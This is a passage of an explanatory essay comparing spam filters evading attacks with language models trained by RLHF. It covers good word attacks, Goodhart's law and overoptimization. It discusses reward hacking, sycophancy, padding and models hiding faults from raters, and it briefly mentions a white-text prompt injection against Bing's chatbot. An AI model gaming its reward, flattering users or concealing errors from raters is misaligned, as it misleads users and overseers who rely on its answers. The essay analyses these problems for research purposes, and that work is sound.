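# What the spam filtering arms race predicts about models optimized against human raters

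## How spam filters and reward models score text

Spam is unwanted electronic messages sent indiscriminately to large numbers of people. A spam filter is a program that tries to recognize them and keep them out of the inbox. Since the late 1990s, filters have used examples of good and bad mail to learn which words indicate spam, and spammers have reworded their messages to get through.

A similar loop now shapes chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted preference. Spammers have been adapting their text to filters for more than two decades. The question is whether that history predicts the effects of RLHF, and in particular whether models trained to please raters come to favor persuasive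 surface features, such as length or a confident tone, over correctness and usefulness.

### A spam filter as a weighted sum

A statistical filter starts by counting how many spam and legitimate ("ham") messages contain each word. In an example from Cormack's *Email Spam Filtering* (2008), the word "money" occurs in 100 spam messages and 5 ham messages. The odds that a message containing "money" is spam are then 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. If the sample holds 1,000 messages of each kind, the odds for a message without the word are 900 to 995, close to even. Many filters ignore missing words because they carry so little evidence.

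One word seldom settles the matter, so the filter has to combine many. The classic method is naive Bayes. It is naive because it assumes that, within spam and within ham, each word turns up independently of the others. That is plainly false: a message with the word "sildenafil" is far more likely than most to contain "Viagra" as well. Cormack's verdict is that such filters sort mail adequately even though their probability estimates are often far off. The attraction of the assumption is that the odds from separate words simply multiply, so their logarithms add:

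log-odds(spam, given the message) = log-odds(spam) + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | ham) ]

The filter starts with the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam, estimated before considering its words, then adds one number for each word the message contains. The number is positive for a word more common in spam, negative for a word more common in legitimate mail, and near zero for a word equally common in both. If the total passes a threshold, the filter sends the message to the spam folder.

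The programmer Paul Graham published real numbers of this kind. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, computed them from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ham messages in his own mail. Four words from one of his spam messages show the arithmetic, with even odds at the start, so that the first term is zero:

| Word | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.990 | +4.6 |
| enter | 0.908 | +2.3 |
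| sorry | 0.082 | −2.4 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.8 |
| All four | 0.94 | +2.7 |

Graham's threshold was a probability of 0.9, or a log-odds of 2.2, so the message counts as spam on these four words. Another word from the same message, "shortest", has a probability of 0.047 and a log-odds of about −3.0. Including it lowers the total to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the filter lets the message through, although the offer in it has not changed. (Graham's filter used the fifteen most telling words and arrived at 0.9027, just over the threshold.) Spammers began adding innocent words on purpose, which is called the good word attack.

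The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Losing a job offer is much worse than receiving an unwanted advertisement. The early filter described in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) therefore discarded a message only when its computed probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. Graham got a similar safety margin by counting every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice.

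### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe for RLHF, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on sample answers that people had written, so that it would respond to requests. They then used human feedback in three steps.

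For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. Each rater saw a prompt with four to nine of the model's answers and ranked them. Rankings are easier to collect than grades. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons are almost as useful. Even so, two InstructGPT raters agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

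**The reward model.** Next, the team trained a model to predict the raters' choices. A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The link between that number and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)) )

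The formula makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A depend only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves these chances unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data about 72% of the time and those of other raters about 70%, roughly as well as one rater predicts another.

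**Policy training.** The model under training, which researchers call the policy, now answers a large number of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average, over prompts x and the policy's answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Training therefore favors a policy that gets a high reward while staying close to that starting point. If an answer becomes ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 2.3 times β.

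*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy maximizing only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. But the penalty is the same whether the policy makes a correct answer ten times as likely or does the same for a padded one.

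The training method did well on raters' preferences and on some other measures. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### From word counts to chatbots

Word-based spam filtering predates learning from human comparisons by about two decades. In *Spam*, Brunton traces it to ifile, a mail-sorting program from 1996, and to several Bayesian filters from 1998. Those filters threw away too much real mail to catch on. Graham's August 2002 essay prompted programmers to build new ones, and there were soon more than thirty. Learning from human comparisons began in simulated robotics and Atari games, where *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people choose between short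 segments of an agent's behavior. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a version of GPT-2 in 2019, InstructGPT followed in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. According to the RLHF Book, later training now combines RLHF with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

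### How the two line up

A spam filter's score is the log-odds that a message is spam. Similarly, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, as Ouyang and colleagues note. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier as the reward model. They trained it to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, then trained a language model to continue passages from books, with the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Without a KL penalty, they write, the result would be incoherent text.

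| Role | Email | Web search | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Spammer | Page author | Policy |
| Judge | Spam filter | Search ranker | Reward model |
| Person the judge stands in for | Recipient | Searcher | Rater |
| Route to a better score | Disguise | Disguise or a better page | Cues or a better answer |

Spammers try to lower their score while policy training raises the reward, but these objectives differ only in sign. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes the spammer's aim as making spam and legitimate mail indistinguishable to the filter.

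Graham could look up the weight of "madam" in a table, but InstructGPT's reward model was a neural network with six billion parameters. A phrase that helps one answer may hurt another, so finding out which cues the model rewards takes experiments. The human judgments behind the two systems also differ. Cormack estimates that people seriously disagree about whether a message is spam for perhaps 3% of messages, while the InstructGPT raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. These figures measure different things, since most spam is blatant and two answers to one prompt can be nearly as good as each other. Still, a reward model learns from less consistent judgments, which leaves more room for a cue to tip the choice. The raters also had to infer what the customers who had written the prompts wanted, whereas email users who report spam are judging messages sent to them.

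Web search is an intermediate case between email and RLHF. Cormack treats web spam as spam delivered through a search engine, and search engine optimization (SEO) consists of changing pages so that they rank higher. Some of those changes are tricks, but making a page more useful can also raise its rank, whereas a seller of fake pills can't get past an email filter by being more useful.

### Surface features and quality

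A *judge* is whatever scores or accepts a text, whether a filter, a search ranker, a human rater or a reward model. A *proxy* is a measurable score used in place of the quality someone wants. A *surface feature*, or cue, is a property of a text that can change without affecting whether the text is correct or useful, such as its length, wording, formatting or confident tone.

A cue can be excellent evidence for a while. Sahami and colleagues gave their filter about 20 features besides words and phrases, including the hour of arrival (most junk came at night) and whether a message had attachments (most junk had none). With these and some hand-picked phrases added, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk in a test of 251 messages and discarded no real mail. Brunton, looking back, considers the same features almost entirely wrong within about a decade. They described the habits of spammers in 1998,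 which spammers could easily change.

Human judges use cues as well. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize articles, it learned to copy whole sentences. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. One explanation the researchers offer is that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. This check is sensible, but a model trained on the raters' choices can learn to pass it.

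Telling a cue from quality is harder than the definition suggests. The RLHF Book compares two answers about sleeping better, one a plain sentence and the other a long reply with headings, lists and bold type. The long reply also contains advice that the short one lacks, such as getting light in the morning, so a rater who prefers it may be responding to the formatting or the advice. Tone is also hard to separate from quality, since a warm reply may actually be better for someone panicking about a presentation.

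A judge rewards a surface feature if changing that feature while holding the content fixed changes the score. A fair test of whether training favors surface features over quality needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, such as whether code runs or whether an answer matches one known to be correct. Training favors surface features if the score keeps rising while this outside measure stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Lambert's example is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

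There are three competing views of what the history of spam implies for language models, and they differ on points that researchers can at least partly measure: how fast judges lose accuracy, whether closing one loophole opens another, whether the highest-scoring texts are worse, and whether raters notice. The first view is that every judge scores some cues along with quality, and hard optimization finds those cues because they are easy to change, so language models should learn to exploit them as spammers did. The second, more hopeful view is that filters stayed useful because they kept learning from new mail, and that reward models can keep up too if developers retrain them on fresh comparisons. The third rejects the analogy because a spammer has a bad message to get past the filter, while a model in training has no fixed message and can score higher by giving better answers.

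## The first view: optimizing against a judge favors the cues it scores

Surface cues are often good evidence of quality in text written without the judge in mind. But someone who wants a higher score can either improve the text or just add the cues, and will usually do whichever is easier. If adding the cues is easier, they soon appear as often in bad text as in good text, and the judge becomes less accurate.

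This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the reward is the measure and training makes it the target, so on this view models should learn whichever rewarded cues are easy to produce. Spam filters are a good place to start, because researchers can look up exactly how much each word affects a filter's score.

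### The price of a disguise

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek calculated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, 2005). They used messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that arrived before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 that other users received in the first eight days of May.

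One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression. The second also adds up word weights, but it adjusts them together to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects users' labeling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

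To compare the weights, they rescaled them so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight was about the same in both filters, −0.0243 in naive Bayes and −0.0229 in maximum entropy. At those averages, a spammer would need 42 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 44 to get half past maximum entropy.

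The strongest words differed much more. The most negative weight was −0.1329 in naive Bayes and −0.6346 in maximum entropy. A spammer who adds the strongest word and then average ones needs 37 words against naive Bayes (0.1329 + 36 × 0.0243 = 1.008) but only 17 against maximum entropy (0.6346 + 16 × 0.0229 = 1.001).

So the filter that made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail was easier to fool once a spammer knew its best words. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter with smaller weights, attacks took 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail. Two filters don't establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging reward models by how well they predict raters' choices. A reward model might do well on that test by relying on a cue that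 stops being reliable once a policy starts to exploit it.

The spammer also has to find the right words. Random words from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Very common English words did help, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them. A better method was to pick words that are much more frequent in ordinary writing than in spam, which requires no contact with the filter at all. Spammers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked did better still:

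| What the spammer has to go on | Words to beat naive Bayes | Words to beat maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text and spam | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The figures in the top row assume a lucky choice of text. News articles yielded the 112-word list against naive Bayes, but a list from the same articles needed 735 words against maximum entropy. Sending test messages removes that guesswork. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 of them to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

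A policy in RLHF has a large advantage over these spammers because it gets a numerical score for every answer it tries, while they learned only whether a message got through.

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining as a defense. They first added up to 100 good words to each spam message, stopping as soon as it got past the filter. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked almost none. After they retrained both filters on a separate set of 5,000 messages in which the spam contained such words, both blocked slightly more spam than they originally had, except that maximum entropy blocked 0.15% less against one of the word lists.

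Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only remedy they knew. However, their spammer used the same word lists before and after the retraining, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the spammer looks for new words. They wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### When faking is cheaper than quality

The argument depends on whether honest improvement or gaming the judge takes less effort. If honest improvement is the easiest way to a higher score, optimizing against the judge produces it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when scoring leads to honest improvement and when it leads to gaming.

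Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks. A student can also cheat on the test, which raises only the test mark, or copy the homework, which raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of cheating raises the test mark as much as an hour and a half of studying, and an hour of copying does the same for the homework mark. Replacing an hour of study then takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 80 minutes in all. Studying is therefore the faster way to raise both marks, even though it is slower for either one alone, and the teacher can get the student to study by balancing the weights of the two marks.

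Now suppose that cheating and copying are each three times as efficient as studying. Twenty minutes of each can then replace an hour of studying, so no grading scheme in which better marks earn a better grade will make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that no such scheme can induce the effort the evaluator wants if some mix of other actions raises every measured feature at least as much for less effort. If there is no such mix, a simple weighted sum of the features can.

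The KL penalty is larger for some changes in a language model's behavior than for others. For the training objective given earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of any feature by e^(bonus/β), where the bonus is the extra reward the feature earns. If the bonus is three times β, the odds go up about 20-fold. If the reward model gives this same bonus for padding as for correctness, a model that used to pad 10% of its answers will pad 69% of them. On a hard problem that it used to solve once in 10,000 attempts, its success rate will rise to only 0.2%. On an easy problem that it already solved 90% of the time, it will be right more than 99% of the time.

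The argument that optimization favors the cues that are easiest to produce is therefore strongest for hard tasks, where a model that can't give the right answer has little way to raise its score except through cues. If the model can already give the right answer and the reward model can recognize it, training will make the model give that answer more often.

### From search engines to human raters

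People who extend this argument from spam to AI usually use search engines as their example. Schneier and Donath (2024), in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, begin by saying that Google "cannot read" and has to use proxies for a page's meaning and quality. Early search engines looked for keywords, so scammers hid keywords in their pages. Google then introduced PageRank, which rates a page by the number and quality of the pages that link to it, and scammers built networks of sites to supply the links.

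Honest writers adapted as well. When a rumor spread that Google considered how long readers spent on a page, writers padded their pages. Schneier and Donath think this may be one reason online recipes open with long reminiscences. This is the closest parallel to RLHF in their essay, because the recipe was real and the writer had nothing to disguise. In their own forecast, though, the language model is the judge and other people optimize against it. They expect companies and politicians to shape web pages so that chatbots will mention them favorably, much as the computer scientist Mark Riedl got Bing's chatbot to call him a time travel expert by putting an instruction in white text on a white page.

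Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied the search example to human raters in a comment on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021), a post about having AI systems argue in front of a human judge. AltaVista, an early search engine, could find omelet recipes by looking for pages that used the word "omelet" a lot. This worked until spammers began filling their Viagra sales pages with the word. Nobody had written such pages before, so the link between the word and the recipes had never been tested against them.

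Yudkowsky's mathematical version splits the score U into the true value V and an error D, so that U = V + D. If V and D are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and equal variance, then an item with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance of the true value, an item with a score of 11 has an expected true value of only 1. In this simple case, an item chosen for its high score is expected to be much worse than its score suggests, but still a little better than average.

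The problem is worse when the judge's errors are much larger for some kinds of text than for others. The highest scores then tend to go to the kinds of text the judge gets most wrong, and a wider search is more likely to find them. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that produces sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100, which is close to what RLHF does. He wrote that people's ability to recognize good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search", roughly the intensity that other people could apply in the past. A system that earns higher ratings than any human writer must be searching harder than that.

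Richard Ngo agreed, and took this as a reason to develop debate, which might let people judge more complicated arguments before their judgment fails. Another commenter, William_S, said the problem needn't arise if people rated each step of a mathematical proof separately, because a harder theorem requires more steps but not harder ones. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo estimated how much search human judgment can withstand. The argument makes a limit likely, but it isn't evidence that any particular chatbot has reached it.

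Scott Emmons, who co-wrote a mathematical study of RLHF with raters who can't see everything, says in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that RLHF maximizes how good the rater believes the result to be. A model can raise that belief by hiding faults, as a child does by sweeping dirt under the couch. It can also correct the rater's doubts about good work, like a child who carries the broom through the living room so that the parents will see it. The detour takes time and interrupts the parents' television, but it leaves them better informed.

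Emmons and his colleagues proved that if the policy RLHF favors most is not the best one by the rater's true preferences, it must be doing at least one of these things. If the rater's beliefs are perfectly accurate, neither problem occurs. Training therefore does push the model toward deception, but it also pushes the model toward showing good work, and the theorem doesn't show which push is stronger.

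Early chatbots did pick up the kinds of habits this view predicts. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists stock phrases, excessive apologies, hedging and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. One sample output repeats the word "Javascript" over and over, much like keyword spam. Lambert attributes these habits to biases toward flattery, length and formatting that were already in the preference data and that training amplified. But a list of memorable failures can't show how common they were, or whether the same training also made the models more accurate.

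AI researchers now widely accept this mechanism and call it reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes it to reward models' reliance on features that merely correlate with quality. Judging answers against a rubric, a written list of separate criteria, doesn't remove the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declines.

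### What the view predicts for RLHF

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the argument into a forecast about particular cues. They borrow a model from economics in which a worker with limited effort neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure. In their version the worker is an AI system, and each aspect of its output has a distortion index:

D = λ · (r / w) + (1 − λ)

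Here w is how much the designer cares about the aspect, and r is how much weight the reward model gives it, with r = 0 for anything the reward model doesn't score. λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behavior. If λ = 0.8 and the reward model gives agreeing with the user twice the weight the designer does, agreement has an index of 1.8. If it gives accuracy half the designer's weight, accuracy has an index of 0.6. An aspect that the reward model doesn't score has an index of 0.2. The higher the index, the more training favors that aspect compared with what the designer wants. The effort each aspect takes also matters. In Wang and Huang's example, formatting takes little effort, while factual accuracy takes a lot.

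They prove that under these assumptions the system always falls short of the best output it could have produced with the same effort. This result is weaker than it may seem, because it compares the system with an ideal, not with the model before training. A model could improve in every respect during training and still fall short of that ideal.

*Sailing by the Stars* goes further and concludes from Goodhart's law that optimization will eventually exploit any proxy reward. No experiment could refute that, since the exploitation might always come later. To be testable, the view has to make predictions about the judges and the amounts of training that developers actually use. It makes at least four:

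- If developers train a policy against a reward model that they don't update, the reward will keep rising while an outside measure, such as the share of correct answers, levels off and then falls. The view is wrong about current practice if the two rise together for as long as developers normally train.
- The cues that increase most will be the ones that the reward model overpays for and the model already produces easily, and the increase will be largest on tasks the model can't do well. Researchers can measure this before training, by editing answers to add a cue and checking how the reward changes. If those measurements don't predict which cues increase, the cheapest-cue argument has failed.
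- When developers penalize one of these cues, another will take its place. A penalty that makes answers better by the outside measure, without any other cue increasing, would be evidence against the view.
- Raters will accept wrong answers more often after training than before, especially on questions they have no means of checking. The opposite result, in which raters approve of more answers and are also right about more of them, would mean that the model had earned its higher scores by giving better answers.

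## The second view: a judge that keeps learning can keep up

Lowd and Meek's filters recovered from the good word attack once they had trained on spam containing those words. On the second view, the same thing happened across email filtering. Spammers kept finding weaknesses, but the messages that exploited them became training examples, and email stayed usable. If reward models can learn in the same way, any one reward model's flaws matter less than how quickly developers correct them.

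### Two decades of accuracy figures

The most careful early tests were the spam evaluations of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran from 2005 to 2007. According to Cormack, who helped design them, 35 participants submitted filters, and the organizers tested these on ten collections totaling 721,461 messages. Each filter scored the messages in order of arrival and received the correct label after each one, a procedure that Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes as "simulating ideal user feedback".

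Cormack reports errors as 1-AUC, the chance that a random legitimate message gets a more spam-like score than a random spam message. On the public collection from 2007, the best filters had a 1-AUC of 0.006%, or about six in 100,000. By Cormack's rough conversion, a filter with a 1-AUC of 0.01% misses about 1% of spam when its threshold blocks one legitimate message in 1,000.

Three of the collections came from one person's mail, captured at different times between 2004 and 2007. Spam rose from 82% to 95% of that mail over the period. Yet errors fell for the three learning methods with results for all three collections, from 0.04% to 0.08% on the first collection to 0.022% to 0.028% on the last. The last collection was also more than three times as large as the first, which gave the filters more to learn from. On the first collection, the hand-written rules in the popular filter SpamAssassin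 had an error of 0.80%, compared with 0.15% for its learning component.

The spammers behind these messages were trying to beat the filters of the time, but a stored message can't change in response to the filter under test. TREC therefore measured accuracy against ordinary evasion, not against someone probing a particular filter. The results also depended on the ideal feedback, since filters did worse when labels came late and much worse when they got labels for only some of the recipients.

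Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, has been running live spam through commercial filters since 2009. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99% of the spam in *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), 99.992% in the December edition of *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), and 99.982% in the May 2026 edition (Răileanu and Luca, 2026). It blocked no legitimate mail in any of the three tests.

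Catch rates fell earlier in 2012 but had recovered by November (Virus Bulletin, 2012). Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) warns that a 98% catch rate in one test may not mean the same as 98% in another. The figures are good evidence that filtering didn't collapse, but they can't show small changes over time.

In May 2026, Bitdefender and seven other commercial filters each caught between 99.90% and 99.99% of 97,781 spam messages without blocking any of 1,177 legitimate ones. A filter that blocks one legitimate message in 400 could still block none in a sample of that size. Results for half of the products in the test were private, so the published ones may be better than average. The published results also include the free filter Rspamd, which caught only 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate mail.

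For the large mail providers, most of the available figures are their own claims:

| Provider | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, basic filter | Missed 108 of 25,610 spam messages (0.4%) and blocked 5 of 376 legitimate ones in May 2026 | Virus Bulletin |
| Gmail | Blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts (September 2025) | Google |
| Gmail | Blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware (undated) | Google |

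The Microsoft figures come from Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), which warns that they reflect one configuration and one mix of mail and are a poor guide to Microsoft 365 in general. The September claim comes from Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025). The broader claim comes from Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, which also reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If Gmail misses 0.1% at that volume, about 10,000 spam messages get through every minute.

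### Labels from the people who get the mail

Filters need new examples because spam keeps changing. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied 5.5 million spam messages from one archive, collected between 1998 and 2013. The typical phrases in June 1998 advertised dental plans. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004. After that, the most common topic alternated among software, sex products, medicines and several others. Malicious attachments change even faster. Google says 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

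Recipients supply many of the new examples. When someone reports a message as spam, or rescues one from the spam folder, the provider gets a label for the kind of mail arriving now. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, says a new language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before and has helped Gmail block 20% more spam. Microsoft (2026) says it introduced a system of AI agents in November 2025 to grade the messages users submit. Both are company claims, but they show that providers consider these reports worth processing at scale.

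The labels don't have to be perfect. Cormack cites error rates of 3% for Hotmail users who classified their own mail and nearly 7% for volunteers who judged other people's messages online. A filter also doesn't need a label for every message. In one TREC task, filters could request only a limited number of labels, and the best entries requested them for the messages whose scores were closest to the threshold.

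Recipients usually know whether they wanted a message, however. If they don't recognize a trick, such as a phishing email, they won't report it. Raters are in that position when they compare two answers to a question they can't answer themselves. Collecting more of their comparisons will average out careless mistakes, but if most raters fall for the same confident error, the reward model will learn to score it higher.

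### Evidence that is hard to rewrite

Spammers can put any words they like in a message, but they have less control over where it comes from. A blacklist records the internet addresses of computers that have been sending spam, and a mail server can refuse messages from those computers without reading them. To get around this, spammers need computers that aren't yet on the list.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) observed this from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Of the 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Most of these were already listed when they received their instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. After the listing, a smaller share of their messages got through at most of the domains they sent to.

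Authentication is a second kind of evidence. With DKIM, for example, a mail server adds a cryptographic signature that identifies the domain responsible for the message. A spammer who copies a bank's wording still can't forge the bank's signature.

A spammer can still send from someone else's account. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message that arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used work-tracking service. The attacker had written only the text inside, and the message carried a valid signature because Jira's own systems had sent it. Another message came from what was probably a hacked Microsoft 365 account and passed every authentication check. TechRadar's *Nearly two thirds of spam came from US based infrastructure* reports an estimate by the security company VIPRE that 33% of commercial spam in early 2026 came through compromised accounts. So spammers can game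 this evidence too, but they have to take over an account or misuse a trusted service, which is harder than adding a few words.

### The economics of spam

Filters don't have to stop every message if they can make spam unprofitable. To find out how much spammers earn, Kanich and colleagues ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions from Storm's controllers to the computers sending the spam. As the instructions passed through, the researchers replaced the links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy they had built. The copy recorded each click on "Checkout" and then showed an error page, so a "sale" in this study is an attempt to buy.

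In 26 days, Storm addressed almost 350 million pharmacy emails through these relays. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails.

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so a pharmacy that paid that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves and sending the emails for far less. They estimated that the whole botnet could have brought in about $3.5 million a year in sales, but thought the profit margin might be small enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defenses. These revenue estimates are based on only 28 orders from a single campaign, and the researchers caution against applying their sales rate elsewhere.

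Filtering raises the cost of each sale. If a filter lets half as many messages through, the spammer has to send twice as many to reach the same number of people. The researchers also had Storm send the pharmacy emails to test accounts. About 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. But many smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter, so spammers could still make money from their users.

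### A filter that good words cannot fool

Retraining teaches a filter about the good words that spammers have already used. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make all good words useless in advance. The attack depends on the negative weights that an ordinary filter gives to innocent words. A non-negative filter doesn't have any:

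1. During training, the program resets any weight that falls below zero to zero. Words typical of legitimate mail end up with a weight of zero.
2. Training also sets the threshold for blocking, which is always above zero, so an empty message gets through.
3. Adding a word to a message can now raise its total or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If the filter blocks a message, it will also block that message with any number of extra words.

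In Graham's example, "madam" and "enter" had weights of +4.6 and +2.3, and the innocent word "shortest" had a weight of −3.0. If the filter ignores innocent words, a spammer can't lower the 6.9 total of the first two by adding "shortest". But innocent words also can't offset "madam" and "enter" in an honest letter. A low threshold would then block such letters, while a high one would let more spam through.

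Fleshman and colleagues measured this on mail from TREC. They assumed the spammer knew every weight and could add the best words available.

| Test mail | Filter | Added words needed for all spam to evade it | Accuracy without an attack | Spam missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | Ordinary | 7 | 96.5% | 0.7% |
| TREC 2006 | Non-negative | No number is enough | 82.6% | 18.0% |
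| TREC 2007 | Ordinary | 4 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| TREC 2007 | Non-negative | No number is enough | 93.6% | 6.0% |

Judging from the published figures, the non-negative filter also blocked about 15% of legitimate messages in the 2006 mail, compared with about 5% for the ordinary one. Few people would accept losing that much legitimate mail. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. Spammers could still remove or disguise the spammy words, though that takes more work than adding innocent ones.

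The method suits spam because an empty message is harmless. A reward model built the same way would only deduct points, so a blank answer would get the highest possible score.

### Spam written by language models

Language models let spammers produce fluent, varied text at almost no cost. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, warn that such messages may get past filters designed for more obvious spam, and their tests of six neural-network filters included AI-generated emails. Filters that check only text can be fragile. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reduced a filter's accuracy from 99% to 40% by changing individual characters. But their own tests used older public collections of email and filters that checked only the text, whereas a mail provider can also check the sender.

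The commercial results from May 2026 suggest that filters have held up so far. By then spammers had been able to use capable language models for more than three years, and the best filters still missed no more than one spam message in 1,000. Virus Bulletin doesn't separate AI-written messages from the rest, so its tests can't show whether they get through more often. The three difficult messages that Răileanu and Luca describe didn't depend on especially good writing, and two were short and plain. They were hard to catch because they came through trusted services and kept the harmful content behind a link.

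### What the view predicts for RLHF

The second view is consistent with the claim that a policy will exploit a reward model that never changes. On this view, the damage will stay small if developers maintain reward models the way mail providers maintain spam filters. They would repeatedly collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, which is known as iterated RLHF. They would also rely more on verifiable rewards, which are harder to fake.

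If this view is right, any gap between the reward and an outside measure of quality should shrink after each retraining, and it shouldn't be larger after five rounds than after one. Padding or flattery that increased in one round should decrease in the next, once raters have seen enough of it to mark it down. Gaming should also be rarer on tasks where the reward includes a reliable check than on tasks where raters can judge only from the text. The view is wrong if the gap keeps growing despite fresh labels, or if retraining removes only the tricks that raters notice while the policy gets better at others.

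## The third view: a model in training is not a spammer

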